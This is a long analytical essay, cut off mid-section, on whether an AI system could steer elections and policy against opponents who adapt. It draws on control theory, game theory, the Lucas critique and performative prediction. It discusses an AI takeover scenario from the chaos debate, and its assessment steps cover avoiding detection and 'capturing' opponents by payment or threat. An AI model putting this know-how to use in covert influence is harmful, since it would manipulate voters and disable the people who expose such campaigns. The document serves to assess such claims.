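# Steering political systems against opponents who adapt

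## Steering by feedback, and the question opponents raise

Steering a political system means acting on it, usually repeatedly, to bring about a chosen outcome, such as a party winning office, a law being passed, or the public losing enthusiasm for an alliance. Election campaigns, lobbyists and governments do this openly. Some states also do it through covert influence operations, which are organised attempts to sway politics while hiding who is behind them. Writers on AI safety have asked whether a sufficiently capable AI system, or people using one, could do it much better than any of these.

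Part of the difficulty is that politics is hard to forecast. But many systems that are hard to forecast can still be steered by steady correction, so being unable to say in January who will win a close election in November doesn't mean that nobody can arrange the result. Unlike a boiler or a weather system, though, politics contains people who notice the steering and resist it.

The *steerer* is the person, state or AI system that tries to move a political system toward a chosen outcome. An *opponent* is anyone inside the system with their own goals who acts to undo or expose the steering, such as a rival party, a journalist or a regulator.

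### What a feedback loop needs

A household thermostat has the four parts that every feedback loop needs: a target, say 20°C; a thermometer to measure the temperature; a boiler to change it; and a rule that runs the boiler when the room is below 20°C and stops it when the room is above. Without forecasting the weather, it holds the room near 20°C through a cold snap, an open window or a room full of guests, because each of these changes the temperature and the rule corrects wrong temperatures whatever their cause.

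Without a thermometer, the householder could run the boiler on a timer. On Sunday they read the forecast, work out how many hours of heat each day will need, and set the schedule for the week. This is an *open-loop plan*, a sequence of actions fixed in advance from a prediction and not corrected along the way. How well it works depends on the forecast. If Wednesday turns out five degrees colder than expected, the house is cold that day. *Closed-loop steering* means repeatedly acting, measuring the result and correcting the next action.

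An election campaign that uses polls is a closed loop with worse instruments. Its target might be 51 per cent of the vote in one state. It measures support with polls and acts through advertisements, visits and door-to-door volunteers. The campaign manager makes corrections mostly by judgement, such as moving money to places where the lead has narrowed or dropping a slogan that tested badly. The manager can do this without a theory of why support slipped in one county, but the advertisements must move votes in the expected direction. If they put voters off, the campaign will buy more of them each time its polls fall.

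In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) apply the same scheme well outside engineering, and count political parties and schoolteachers among the things that can be in control. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they divide the loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention. Control also requires "requisite variety", which means enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbances get in the way. A house with a perfect thermostat can still be cold in a hard winter if its boiler is too small, and a campaign with superb polling but no money has much the same problem.

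### What delay does to a correction

Among the ways a loop can fail, Chin and colleagues list indicators that lag and actions that come at the wrong time. Both are effects of *feedback delay*, the time between an action and a usable measurement of its effect. A small equation shows how much harm it does. Let x(t) be the gap between the present state and the target at step t, for instance the number of points by which a candidate falls short. At each step the steerer removes a fraction k of the gap as last measured, and that measurement is d steps old:

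x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d)

With no delay, each step multiplies the gap by 1 − k. A k of 0.5 halves the gap at each step, and a k of 1 closes it in one step. Between 1 and 2, the steerer overshoots by less each time, and above 2, each overshoot is larger than the last. So the corrections are stable for any k between 0 and 2.

A delay of one step changes the limit on k. Substituting x(t) = zᵗ gives z² − z + k = 0, and the gap shrinks to zero only if both roots are smaller than 1 in size. The product of the roots is k, and above k = 0.25 they are a complex pair, each of size √k, so the corrections are stable only for k below 1. With a delay of two steps, the equation becomes z³ − z² + k = 0 and the limit drops to 0.618. For a delay of d steps, the limit is 2·sin(π/(4d+2)), or about 0.15 for ten steps.

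Here is the same steerer under three delays, with the same vigorous rule (k = 0.8) and starting gap of 10 points. Positive numbers are points short of the target, and negative numbers are points beyond it.

| Delay | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One step | 10 | 2.0 | −6.0 | −7.6 | −2.8 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 2.9 | −1.5 |
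| Two steps | 10 | 2.0 | −6.0 | −14.0 | −15.6 | −10.8 | 0.4 | 12.9 | 21.5 |

In the bottom row, the steerer makes an eight-point correction, sees no change because the measurement is old, and makes a second correction and then a third. When the first correction appears in the data, the candidate is already 14 points past the target. The campaign then pulls money out of the state for too long. Although no opponent has acted yet, the candidate is worse off after eight steps than at the start.

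Smaller corrections prevent overshoot but take longer to reach the target. The largest k that never overshoots is 0.25 with a delay of one step and about 0.15 with a delay of two. Slower progress is acceptable if the steerer can wait, but a fixed election date may not leave enough time.

Political measurements arrive at very different speeds. Clicks and shares arrive within minutes and donations within hours. A poll takes days and is noisy. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error is about three points either way, and a pollster would need roughly 19,000 people in each of two polls to distinguish a one-point change from sampling error. Votes come every few years, so a steerer who measured success only by elections to the US House of Representatives would get five corrections in a decade. Laws take months or years to pass, and their effects take longer still.

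The fast measurements are mostly stand-ins for the slow ones. A click records attention, which may have little to do with how someone votes and even less to do with which laws pass. Claims that a system can optimise political messages in real time usually describe a fast feedback loop that relies on a stand-in, so the assessor has to ask what connects that stand-in to the outcome the steerer wants.

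### The chaos debate

The equation above describes a system that stays where it is when left alone. Many systems drift, and some drift explosively. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (April 2023) based an argument about the limits of AI on systems that drift explosively. They wanted to challenge the assumption that a superintelligence would have practically unlimited power. They used "superintelligence" to mean something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability that is still bound by the laws of physics.

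They used chaos theory. In a chaotic system, uncertainty grows exponentially with time, so a tiny error in measuring the present soon makes any forecast unreliable. Weather is the standard example. Heninger and Johnson note that after about ten days, the large simulations do worse than a guess from historical averages. Better instruments give limited help, because each extension of the forecast requires multiplying the precision of the measurements again.

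Pinball, a running example in the wider investigation to which the essay belongs, illustrates the arithmetic. On an idealised table with round bumpers 2 cm in radius and 5 cm apart, every bounce multiplies the uncertainty in the ball's position by at least 5. An initial uncertainty the width of an atom grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, more than the radius of a bumper. With an initial uncertainty of a micrometre, the forecast lasts about six bounces, so measuring the position ten thousand times more precisely adds only about six more.

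If parts of the brain are chaotic, even a superintelligence cannot always predict how someone will respond to what it shows or tells them. Heninger and Johnson conclude that this might make precise, long-term manipulation harder. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a companion page from AI Impacts, the research group that published their essay, discusses a story in which an AI confined to a box says something that slightly alters its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends in the AI's takeover. The page calls this sort of argument ridiculous because an unpredictable system somewhere along the chain will break it.

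The argument is sound against that story, because the story describes an extremely long open-loop plan and chaos makes such plans fail. It applies much less to ordinary politics. A campaign doesn't need to predict what one voter will think at a given moment, because it works on averages over millions of people, and the investigation allows that the statistics of a chaotic system are sometimes predictable when its details are not. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) leaves open whether whole societies are chaotic and admits to little expertise. The clearest evidence it cites at that scale concerns road traffic.

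The same page makes a better point about financial markets, which is that if somebody found a predictable pattern, traders would exploit it until it disappeared. This is a different kind of unpredictability, caused by people. Something similar happens when opponents notice a political tactic and change their behaviour in response, which is called *counter-adaptation*.

In online discussions of the essay and its pinball example, critics mainly objected that Heninger and Johnson had tested the wrong ability, because an agent does not need to predict what it can keep correcting. Professional pinball players repeatedly trap the ball on a flipper and shoot it up a ramp that returns it to the flippers, so the ball seldom enters the part of the table where forecasts fail. One critic pointed to experimental fusion reactors, whose turbulent plasma would disperse in milliseconds without fast, fairly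 simple controllers to hold it in place. The same critic added that speed of control, quality of prediction and strength of intervention can substitute for one another.

The pinball table shows why this works. Suppose a player could measure the ball's position to the nearest millimetre and nudge it after every bounce. Each bounce would increase the error from 1 mm to 5 mm, and the player would then correct it back to 1 mm, so atomic precision would be pointless. If the player could act only after every second bounce, the error would reach 25 mm and the method would fail, because the ball could miss the next bumper.

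Another commenter went further and described chaotic systems as steerable, because where small causes have large effects, someone who knows the system's state and dynamics can move it a long way with a very weak push. *Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence*, a separate essay on the same dispute, adds the example of a double pendulum, a chaotic device that rapid vibration can hold upright. It also objects that the chaos argument proves too much, since the same premises would show that people cannot plan either. That objection applies to anyone who thinks chaos makes superintelligence impossible or useless, but mostly not to Heninger and Johnson, who had said explicitly that intelligence keeps some of its value in a chaotic world.

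The two camps were closer than the tone of the exchange suggests. A week before the essay appeared, AI Impacts had written that unpredictable humans "might still be controllable" if the controller can feed in signals of the same sort as the disturbances that the chaos amplifies, and can do so faster than the errors grow. AI Impacts thought complete control of a brain was hopeless, because it would take precise microscopic inputs more than once a second. It thought weather could be partially controlled, by cloud seeding for example, if someone adjusts the inputs every day.

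How fast feedback must be depends on how fast the gap grows. Suppose the gap grows by a factor a at each step when nobody intervenes, so that x(t+1) = a·x(t) − k·x(t−d), where k is the strength of the correction and d is the delay in steps. With a delay of one step, k must exceed a − 1 to shrink the gap and stay below 1 to avoid swings that keep growing. This is possible only if a is less than 2. With a delay of two steps, a must be less than 1.5. A steerer with a good model of the system can do better than this simple rule by projecting the old measurement forward to the present. Prediction therefore still matters in closed-loop steering, but it only has to cover the delay, which is far easier than predicting the outcome.

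Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue, in AI Impacts' summary, that extra intelligence helps more with short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible, than with long-term ones. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts replies that a trade-off between intelligence and a trait such as charisma would produce the same pattern. Feedback is a further problem for the argument, because it divides a long-term goal into a series of short-term ones. A steerer with good measurements along the way could therefore use short-term skill to pursue a long-term goal.

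### The reply that brings in opponents

The systems discussed so far, such as fusion plasma, do not deliberately resist being steered. In the discussion of Heninger and Johnson's essay, a commenter responding to the claim that chaotic systems are steerable described controllers that would resist. The commenter wrote that "active controllers with tighter feedback loops" could compensate for the steerer's push with much less intelligence, "unless your impact can reliably disable them". The commenter added that such controllers could act at random to make themselves harder to predict, and that steering quickly becomes intractable for anyone who cannot keep checking back and intervening again.

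This argument comes from a forum comment and has no data behind it, but the reasoning is good. Cancelling a push takes less understanding than designing one because the opponent, like a thermostat, only has to notice that something has moved and move it back. The system's sensitivity, which seemed to help the steerer, can help anyone. If a small push can swing an election, a rival or a reporter can swing it the other way just as easily.

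The comment does not establish whether political opponents really have faster feedback loops than the steerer. A rival campaign reads much the same polls in the same week. A journalist may need months to trace a covert operation to its source, and a regulator may need years. Some steering goes unnoticed, so nobody actively counters it. Opponents can also overshoot when they respond. Judging a claim of AI-driven political steering therefore means estimating how far the steerer's pushes add up when other people are also measuring and correcting, some of them faster, and the steerer has not managed to disable them.

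### The steps of an assessment

An assessor can take that question in six steps. The order matters, since each step uses what the earlier ones found.

1. Describe the contest. Write down who is steering and toward what, who would want to undo it, and what each side can measure, what it can do and how long it waits for results. A claim that names no measurement is a claim about an open-loop plan, and the objection from chaos applies to it in full.
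2. Allow for learning. Opponents change their behaviour once they have seen a tactic, so its results in the first week may be a poor guide to the tenth.
3. Measure what influence survives a reply. The effect of a message that nobody answers is the wrong number for a contest in which somebody will.
4. Estimate detection, the point at which some opponent has good evidence of the steering. Closed-loop steering requires repeated action, and every repetition is another chance for someone to notice.
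5. Estimate the cost of exposure, the point at which that evidence becomes public. The cost may come as backlash, when the public or elites move against the steerer's aim, or as an institutional response such as a prosecution or an annulled vote. It may also be close to nothing.
6. Check for capture, which means making an opponent stop opposing, by payment, threat, appointment or replacement. The five earlier estimates all assume that the opponents stay in the contest, and a steerer who can remove them invalidates the lot.

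## Describing the contest as a game between controllers

The assessor first describes the contest, beginning with the people who might resist. For example, to assess the claim that an AI system could turn a country's public against a military alliance, an assessor might start with a table like this one, whose entries are invented but typical.

| Opponent | Wants | Can observe | Can do | Usual delay |
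|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governing party, which backs the alliance | To stay in office | Its own polls, rival advertisements | Advertise, make concessions, move the date of a vote | Days |
| Investigative reporter | A story that stands up | Leaks, company records, public posts | Publish | Weeks to months |
| Social media company | To avoid scandal and fines | Logins, payments, patterns of posting | Remove accounts, limit their reach | Hours to months |
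| Election regulator | To enforce the law | Declared spending, complaints | Fine, refer to prosecutors | Months to years |
| Allied government | To keep the alliance | Intelligence reports | Warn, publish, impose sanctions | Weeks to months |

Only the allied government wants the exact opposite of what the steerer wants. The reporter would run the same story about a covert campaign in favour of the alliance, and the governing party might abandon the alliance if that won more votes. An assessor who knows what each opponent wants can judge how long that opponent will keep resisting and what would satisfy them.

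The list of opponents can leave out those who can't observe what the steerer is doing. A regulator who sees only declared spending won't react to undeclared spending until somebody else reports it. But the list should include people who work for the steerer, since a contractor who talks to a reporter can do as much harm as an opponent.

### Resistance with and without a plan

The table omits the general public because most of its resistance is unplanned. *Passive resistance* depends only on the state of the system, as when people vote out of habit or grow bored with a slogan. *Strategic resistance* comes from someone who works out the steerer's goal and chooses a response to defeat it.

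Passive resistance can still be strong. In 1995 the political scientist Christopher Wlezien described the public as a thermostat. When pollsters ask whether the government should spend more or less on something, his model treats the answer as a difference, R = P* − P, where P* is the level of spending people want and P is the current level. If the public wants a defence budget of 100 and the budget is 90, R is 10. If a steerer gets the budget raised to 110, R falls to −10 and the public wants a cut, even though nobody's ideal has changed and no rival has argued against the increase. Wlezien found this pattern in American opinion on defence and social spending.

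A steerer can measure a response like this once and allow for it afterwards, because it does not depend on who raised the budget or why. This suggests testing each source of resistance by asking whether it would change if people learned who was behind the steering. If it would, the assessor should treat it as strategic.

*Disturbance Attenuation Regulator II* (Mannini and Rawlings, 2026) contrasts disturbances that have a separate limit at each step with disturbances that share one budget across all steps. A shared budget lets an adversary save its effort for the moment when it does the most harm. Mannini and Rawlings consider this unrealistic for environmental disturbances and measurement noise, which are not planned, but it describes a rival campaign rather well.

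Timing alone makes a large difference. Suppose 39 per cent of any shift in opinion fades each week, and an opponent pushes opinion by one point a week for ten weeks. On the last day, 2.5 points remain. If the opponent instead concentrates the same effort near the end, 4.0 points remain. Effort here is the sum of the squared weekly pushes.

### A contest with one variable

The simplest model of a strategic opponent has one variable. Let x be the distance from the steerer's target, such as the number of points by which support for the alliance exceeds the level the steerer wants. It changes over time according to

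dx/dt = ax + bu + cv

Here u is the steerer's effort, v is the opponent's, and b and c are how far a unit of each moves the gap. The number a describes what happens when nobody pushes: the gap grows if a is positive and closes by itself if a is negative. The steerer picks u to minimise, and the opponent picks v to maximise, the total over time of

qx² + ru² − sv²

where q is how much the gap matters, r is the price of the steerer's effort and s is the price of the opponent's. Because of the squares, doubling an effort quadruples its cost.

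This is a *zero-sum game*, in which one side's gain equals the other's loss. Its solution is an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. Engineers call it a linear-quadratic game because the equation of motion is linear and the costs are quadratic. *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Two-Person Zero-Sum Differential Games in an Infinite Horizon* (Sun, Yong and Zhang, 2014) dates the field to 1965.

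Suppose that the best play on both sides, starting from a gap of x, costs the steerer px² in total for some number p. As the contest goes on, the steerer pays some of this cost and the remainder shrinks by the same amount. So at equilibrium the present cost and the change in the future cost sum to zero:

qx² + ru² − sv² + 2px(ax + bu + cv) = 0

Minimising the left side over u gives u = −(bp/r)x, and maximising it over v gives v = (cp/s)x. Both players therefore use feedback rules, pushing in proportion to the present gap. Substituting the two rules and dividing by x² leaves

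q + 2ap − Dp² = 0, where D = b²/r − c²/s

D is the steerer's effectiveness per unit cost minus the opponent's. When D is positive, p = (a + √(a² + qD))/D, and the gap closes at the rate √(a² + qD). If several opponents share an aim and work together, their effectiveness adds up. Three opponents who are each 40 per cent as effective as the steerer are together 20 per cent more effective than the steerer.

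### When the opponent is nearly as effective

The table gives p for two kinds of system, with q = 1 and time in weeks. If nobody acts, the gap grows by about 10 per cent a week in the middle column and shrinks by about 39 per cent a week in the right-hand column.

| D | p when a = 0.1 | p when a = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 4.3 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 24 | 0.99 |
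| 0 | No finite value | 1.0 |
| −0.1 | No finite value | 1.1 |
| −0.2 | No finite value | 1.4 |
| −0.25 | No finite value | 2.0 |
| Below −0.25 | No finite value | No finite value |

The steerer's cost, shown in the middle column, rises slowly while the opponent is weak and then very fast as the two sides approach equality. With b, c and r set to 1 and D = 0.01, the steerer pushes by 24.1 points a week for every point of gap, and the opponent pushes back by 23.9. The remaining 0.2 has to overcome the system's own drift as well as close the gap. The steerer still reaches the target, but 99 per cent of its effort goes on cancelling the opponent's.

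To cancel a push bu, the opponent needs v = −bu/c, which costs s(b²/c²)u². This equals the steerer's cost, ru², when D = 0 and is lower when D is negative. If the opponent cancels every push, the gap grows as if the steerer had done nothing, and the total cost has no upper limit. *Two-Person Zero-Sum Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (Sun, 2020) supports this reading of a missing solution by showing that, in such games without randomness, the equation has a solution whenever the values on both sides are finite.

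So far the contest has no end date, which is wrong for an election. Milzman and Maity (2026), in *On Type Deception in Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*, set out the game with a fixed end and any number of variables, as the basis for a study of players who hide their abilities. With one variable, p depends on the time left and satisfies

dp/dt + 2ap + q − Dp² = 0

Setting dp/dt to zero gives back the earlier equation. *Long-Time Behavior of Zero-Sum Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* (2024) examines how the two equations are related as the end date moves further into the future.

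If the contest has an end date, a steerer who is no stronger than the opponent faces a large but finite cost. At a = 0.1 and D = 0, with no extra weight on the final gap, p is 8.6 for a five-week contest, 32 for ten weeks and 268 for twenty. At D = −0.1, p is finite only for contests shorter than about 4.2 weeks. A claim about steering therefore has to include how long the steerer must keep it up. Somebody who could steer a three-week referendum campaign might have no chance of steering a country's foreign policy for ten years.

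### Why the status quo has an advantage

The right-hand column of the table describes a steerer whose target is where the system already comes to rest. When D = 0, the opponent can still cancel every push, but the gap closes anyway and p is 1. A finite value exists even when the steerer is weaker than the opponent, down to D = −a²/q, which is −0.25 here. At exactly −0.25 the gap stops closing, so this case fails Sun and colleagues' condition that, in an equilibrium of a game with no end date, the two strategies together must bring the system to rest.

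Now suppose the defender of the status quo is the player who minimises. A defender with an effectiveness of 1 can hold the system against attackers whose combined effectiveness is below 1.25. This margin grows as the pull back to the resting point gets stronger.

Somebody who wants to move the system has the opposite problem. Suppose opinion rests m points from the steerer's target, so that dx/dt = a(x − m) + bu + cv with a negative. The steerer now has to push forever just to stay in place, and the total cost is infinite even without an opponent. The average cost per week is still finite, and when both sides play to that average, the gap settles at

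m·a²/(a² + qD)

With a = −0.5, q = 1 and a resting point 10 points from the target, a steerer with D = 1 ends up 2 points short. The shortfall is 3.3 points at D = 0.5 and 7.1 points at D = 0.1, and at D = 0 opinion does not move. If the steerer stops pushing, opinion drifts back to its resting point.

Holding a system where it already rests is therefore easier than moving it, which favours defenders of the status quo, but only when the status quo is a resting point. A coalition government whose members have fallen out may collapse unless somebody works to keep it together, which gives the advantage to the people who want it gone. The assessor should ask what would happen if everybody stopped intervening.

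### Planning for the worst

Engineers use the same mathematics even when there is no enemy. A cautious autopilot designer, who does not know what gusts an aircraft will meet, prepares for the worst ones, as if an enemy had chosen them. This approach is called *H-infinity control*, after a mathematical measure of how much a system can amplify a disturbance. Mazumdar (2020), in *Interplay Between Game Theory and Control Theory*, describes it as a game between a controller and nature. Each decision has a guaranteed performance, which is an upper limit on the loss under any disturbance, and the controller looks for the decision with the lowest limit. *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025) notes that in linear systems, under some further conditions, the result is the same as the controller's equilibrium strategy in the zero-sum game.

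The threshold in the one-variable game thus limits what anyone can guarantee. Let b, c, r and q all be 1, and let the size of the disturbances be the sum of their squares over time. In the system with a = 0.1, a steerer who starts on target can guarantee that the cost will be at most slightly above that sum, and no plan can guarantee a cost below it. With a = −0.5, the limit falls to 0.8 times the sum.

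This guarantee leaves the planner worse off when the worst case does not happen. Suppose a steerer in the a = 0.1 system prepares for an opponent 90 per cent as effective, and nobody resists. The steerer pushes by 4.3 points per point of gap, when 1.1 would have been enough. The resulting loss is 2.3x², compared with 1.1x² for a steerer who expected no opponent.

The opposite mistake, planning as if there were no opponent, is worse. A steerer who does this pushes by 1.1 points per point of gap. In a contest with no end date, an opponent only 46 per cent as effective can then drive up the steerer's cost without limit. Planning for that opponent would have kept the cost to about 1.6x². A campaign that does very well in tests without opposition may therefore fail against a fairly weak opponent, even if a better-designed campaign with the same resources would have survived.

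Karapetyan, Iannelli and Lygeros (2022), in *On the Regret of H∞ Control*, compare the worst-case planner with one who knows every disturbance in advance. The worst-case planner's extra loss is at most a constant times the difference between the expected and actual disturbances, plus another constant times the square of that difference. Goel and Hassibi (2021), in *Competitive Control*, note that a controller can perform arbitrarily badly when it meets a kind of disturbance it was not designed for. Their compromise is a controller that keeps its loss within a fixed multiple of what perfect foresight would have achieved. In a simplified model of a Boeing 747 in flight, its loss is at most 77 per cent higher than with perfect foresight, whatever the disturbance.

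If nobody has noticed a campaign, an assessor who assumes perfectly strategic opponents overstates the resistance to it and so understates what the steerer can do.

### Who moves first

In the continuous game above, neither side gains or loses by moving first. The two efforts enter the equations separately, so minimising over u and then maximising over v gives the same value as the reverse order. *Optimal Control and Dissipativity of Linear Hermitian Matrix-Valued Dynamical Systems* (Briat, 2026) states the general requirement, Isaacs' condition, for a much wider class of games.

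When players take turns, the order of moves can determine whether the steerer's loss has a limit. Suppose that in a single round the steerer's push u and the opponent's push v change the gap from x to x + u + v, and the steerer's loss is (x + u + v)² + u² − sv², where s is the penalty on the opponent's effort. If the steerer moves first and the opponent sees u before replying, the loss has a limit only when s is above 1. If the opponent moves first, s only has to be above 0.5. When s is 2, the loss is 0.67x² in either order. When s is 0.8, it is 1.3x² if the steerer moves second and unlimited if the steerer moves first. Goel and Hassibi give the general conditions, which are stricter for a controller that must act before it sees the current disturbance.

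In a *Stackelberg game*, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, a leader commits to a move and a follower sees it and replies. Going first lets the leader set the conditions the follower must respond to, and work out the follower's best reply to each option before picking one. If the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed, the leader may also be able to make a move that the follower would rather accept than fight.

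*The Effect of Network Topology on the Equilibria of Influence-Opinion Games* (Bayiz, Amini and colleagues, 2025) models online influence as a game between an adversary and a defender who wants opinions to stay where they are. In each round, the adversary publishes a message representing a point in a space of opinions, and the defender sees it and publishes an answer. The messages spread through a social network whose members talk mostly to people who think like them, and opposing messages cancel out where they meet. People then tend to move toward whichever message reached them more strongly, but each person's new opinion always depends partly on their original one.

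Bayiz and colleagues ran the game on an artificial network of 3,000 people and on a Facebook network of about 4,000. On both, the adversary drew part of the population toward its target by concentrating on clusters of people who already held nearby opinions, while the defender held the rest. An average over the whole population can hide such a shift, so an assessor should also look at how particular groups have moved.

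The results do not show how much the adversary gained from leading, because Bayiz and colleagues report no runs in which the defender led. They also penalized extreme messages four times as heavily for the defender as for the adversary, reasoning that a defender has to stay neutral. Some of the adversary's success must come from that choice. Their method finds approximate solutions, and the results for the Facebook network fluctuate.

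The adversary also did best when people were moderately connected. When people heard only from those very close to them in opinion, messages did not travel far enough to build a large following. When everybody was connected to everybody else, the two sides' messages cancelled out. A platform that tries to weaken a campaign by changing how widely posts spread could therefore strengthen it, depending on how connected people already are.

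### What these models leave out

An assessor will rarely have good figures for b, c, r and s. The model is more useful for identifying questions to ask: whether the target is a resting point, whether the opponents together can cancel a push using fewer resources than it took, and how long the contest lasts. Several of the model's assumptions can make even its answers to these questions misleading.

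Politics has many players, and adding up the opponents' effectiveness is correct only if they share an aim and coordinate. A newspaper may wait for the regulator to act while the regulator waits for the newspaper, which makes their combined resistance smaller than the sum. *All-Against-One Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (2019) treats a group of players who face a single adversary. Solving this game requires a separate equation for each player, and all the equations have to be solved together.

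Few political contests are zero-sum. The term −sv² counts everything the opponent spends as a gain for the steerer. That may be roughly right for a party that hopes to exhaust a rival's funds before polling day, but it is wrong for someone trying to get a law passed, who gains nothing when a reporter spends money on travel. Bayiz and colleagues avoid the problem by giving each side its own costs, but their game has no single value on which both sides' results depend.

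The rules can also change during the contest. The model treats a, b, c, r and s as fixed, but some of the strongest moves in politics alter them. A ban on a type of advertising lowers b, heavier penalties raise r, and a parliament that postpones a vote changes the end date. A steerer who gains control of the regulator can change the same numbers in the other direction. An assessment based only on how hard each side can push leaves out these rule changes.

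Finally, both players in the one-variable game see the exact gap at every moment and know each other's abilities from the start. Real measurements are late and noisy, and real opponents learn each other's abilities as the contest goes on.

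## Allowing for opponents who learn, randomise and mislead

Opponents who learn during a contest change how they respond to the steerer, so records of how they responded last year may be out of date.

Suppose a governing party's support rose by three points after each of the last four tax rebates, so it decides to announce one every spring. The earlier rebates were a surprise, but the annual ones won't be, and by the third spring the opposition will have its reply ready before the announcement. The three-point rise correctly measured how people behaved when rebates were rare, but it may not hold once they are routine.

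### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, objected to the standard way of forecasting the effects of economic policy. Forecasters used past data to estimate equations for how much households spend and firms invest, then put a new policy into the equations to predict its effects. Lucas pointed out that the equations summarise decisions people made while expecting the old policy to continue. People look ahead when they decide, so a new policy changes their best decisions, and the old equations stop holding. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

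One of his examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. The standard forecast treated any credit as permanent, although governments usually offer such credits for a short time to get firms to buy sooner. In an invented case, a machine costs 100 and loses 15 per cent of its value each year, the firm's cost of capital is 14 per cent, and the credit is 10 per cent of the price. The cost of using the machine for a year is the price after the credit, plus 14 per cent of that amount for capital, minus the value of the remaining 85 per cent of the machine a year later. That value depends on whether buyers will then be getting a credit on new machines.

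| What firms expect | Year's cost without the credit | Year's cost with the credit | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit, then a permanent one | 29.0 | 26.1 | 2.9 |
| A one-year credit after five years without, on average | 30.7 | 17.6 | 13.1 |
| A credit every other year | 37.5 | 17.6 | 19.9 |

In Lucas's model, investment rises in proportion to the fall in cost, so the true effect of switching on a temporary credit is about 4.5 times the standard forecast in the middle row and about 7 times in the bottom row. Lucas assumed that firms adjust fully within a year and expected a more realistic delay to lower these ratios somewhat.

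Here the policy worked better than forecast because the firms were not trying to defeat it and bought while the price was low. Adaptation can make a policy's effect larger or smaller, but an opponent who understands the steerer's aim will choose a response that reduces the effect.

Lucas accepted that the big economic models forecast the next few quarters well. He attributed this to forecasters constantly adjusting them to fit their latest errors. If people's behaviour drifts slowly, a regularly updated model can follow it for a while and still be useless for judging a new policy over ten years. Some policy changes also shift behaviour immediately. If the government announces that an income tax surcharge is temporary, people at once spend a larger share of their after-tax income.

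He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond to a policy must tell them what the policy is. When a policy follows no announced pattern, people discover it gradually, and outsiders cannot predict how they will then behave. Secrecy therefore delays the response to a covert influence operation, but also makes that response harder to predict.

### When refitting settles down

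One response is to keep refitting the model as new data arrive. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) shows when this works. A prediction is *performative* if acting on it changes the thing predicted. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

In a political version with only one number, suppose an advertisement gains 10 points of support if rivals ignore it. The steerer buys airtime in proportion to the gain it predicts, and rivals respond in proportion to the airtime, so each predicted point reduces the actual gain by ε points. If the steerer predicts θ, the actual gain is 10 − εθ, which it uses as its next prediction. With ε = 0.5, the predictions run 10, 5, 7.5, 6.3, 6.9 and settle at 6.7. With ε = 1, they alternate between 10 and 0 forever, and with ε above 1, the swings grow.

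The general condition is ε < γ/β, where ε is the most that the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. γ is a lower limit on how sharply the steerer's penalty for errors curves upwards around the best model, and β is an upper limit on how fast the slope of that penalty changes when the model or the data change. If the condition holds, each refit multiplies the distance to a single stable point by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1. For squared errors, β and γ are equal, so the limit on ε is 1, as in the example.

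A stable model predicts correctly, but the steerer may still achieve little with it. In the example, the steerer accurately forecasts a gain of 6.7 points, a third less than the advertisement would have gained if the opponent had not replied.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that refitting can fail if any one of their assumptions is dropped. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, repeats that there is then no guarantee. However, *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves that refitting can still settle under a different assumption about how the data respond, even when the penalty has no single well-shaped minimum. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) relaxes the limit on ε when only some of the data respond. If half never respond, ε can be twice as large.

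The condition can still hold when opponents act strategically. In the main example in *Performative Prediction*, loan applicants adjust their records to suit the bank's scoring rule, and refitting still works as long as they adjust gently. Refitting can fail when reactions are sharp. In one of the paper's small examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower. No prediction can be right, so refitting alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A newspaper that ignores a campaign until the evidence passes some threshold, and then puts it on the front page, reacts in much this way.

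Opponents who learn violate a more basic assumption of the theory. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model, used at two different times, produces the same data both times. This fails if a rival ignores an advertisement in March but answers it in June. Suppose the predictions in the example have settled at 6.7 and the rivals then get better at replying, so that ε rises from 0.5 to 1.2. The next five gains are 2.0, 7.6, 0.9, 8.9 and −0.7. The steerer has not changed its method, and it could not have foreseen these swings from its earlier success.

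Several people refitting their models at once can destabilise a system even when none of them is trying to thwart the others. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, studied predictors who forecast the same outcome and also influence it, like hedge funds whose trades move the prices they forecast. If each predictor updates slowly enough, the predictions settle. But for any fixed speed of updating, there are cases in which the predictions become chaotic once the combined influence is large enough. The result comes from a simple regression problem, so it shows that adding predictors can destabilise a system, but it can't be used to estimate how many campaigns would destabilise an electorate.

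### Games in which nobody settles

Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, studied players with interests of their own. They generated two-player games at random, with 50 possible moves for each player and payoffs that stayed fixed while the players learned. They varied how far the players' interests conflicted, from zero-sum games to games in which the two players' payoffs were unrelated.

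Each player keeps a score Q for every move and updates it after each round:

Q(next) = (1 − α)·Q(now) + the move's average payoff against the opponent's current play

The player then chooses each move with a probability proportional to e^(βQ). The parameter α is the rate of forgetting. When α is 0, the player weighs all past rounds equally, and when it is 1, only the latest round counts. The parameter β, which is separate from the β in the refitting condition, sets how strongly the player favours moves with high scores. Galla and Farmer mostly set it at 0.01, which makes a move 2.7 times as likely as one that scores 100 less.

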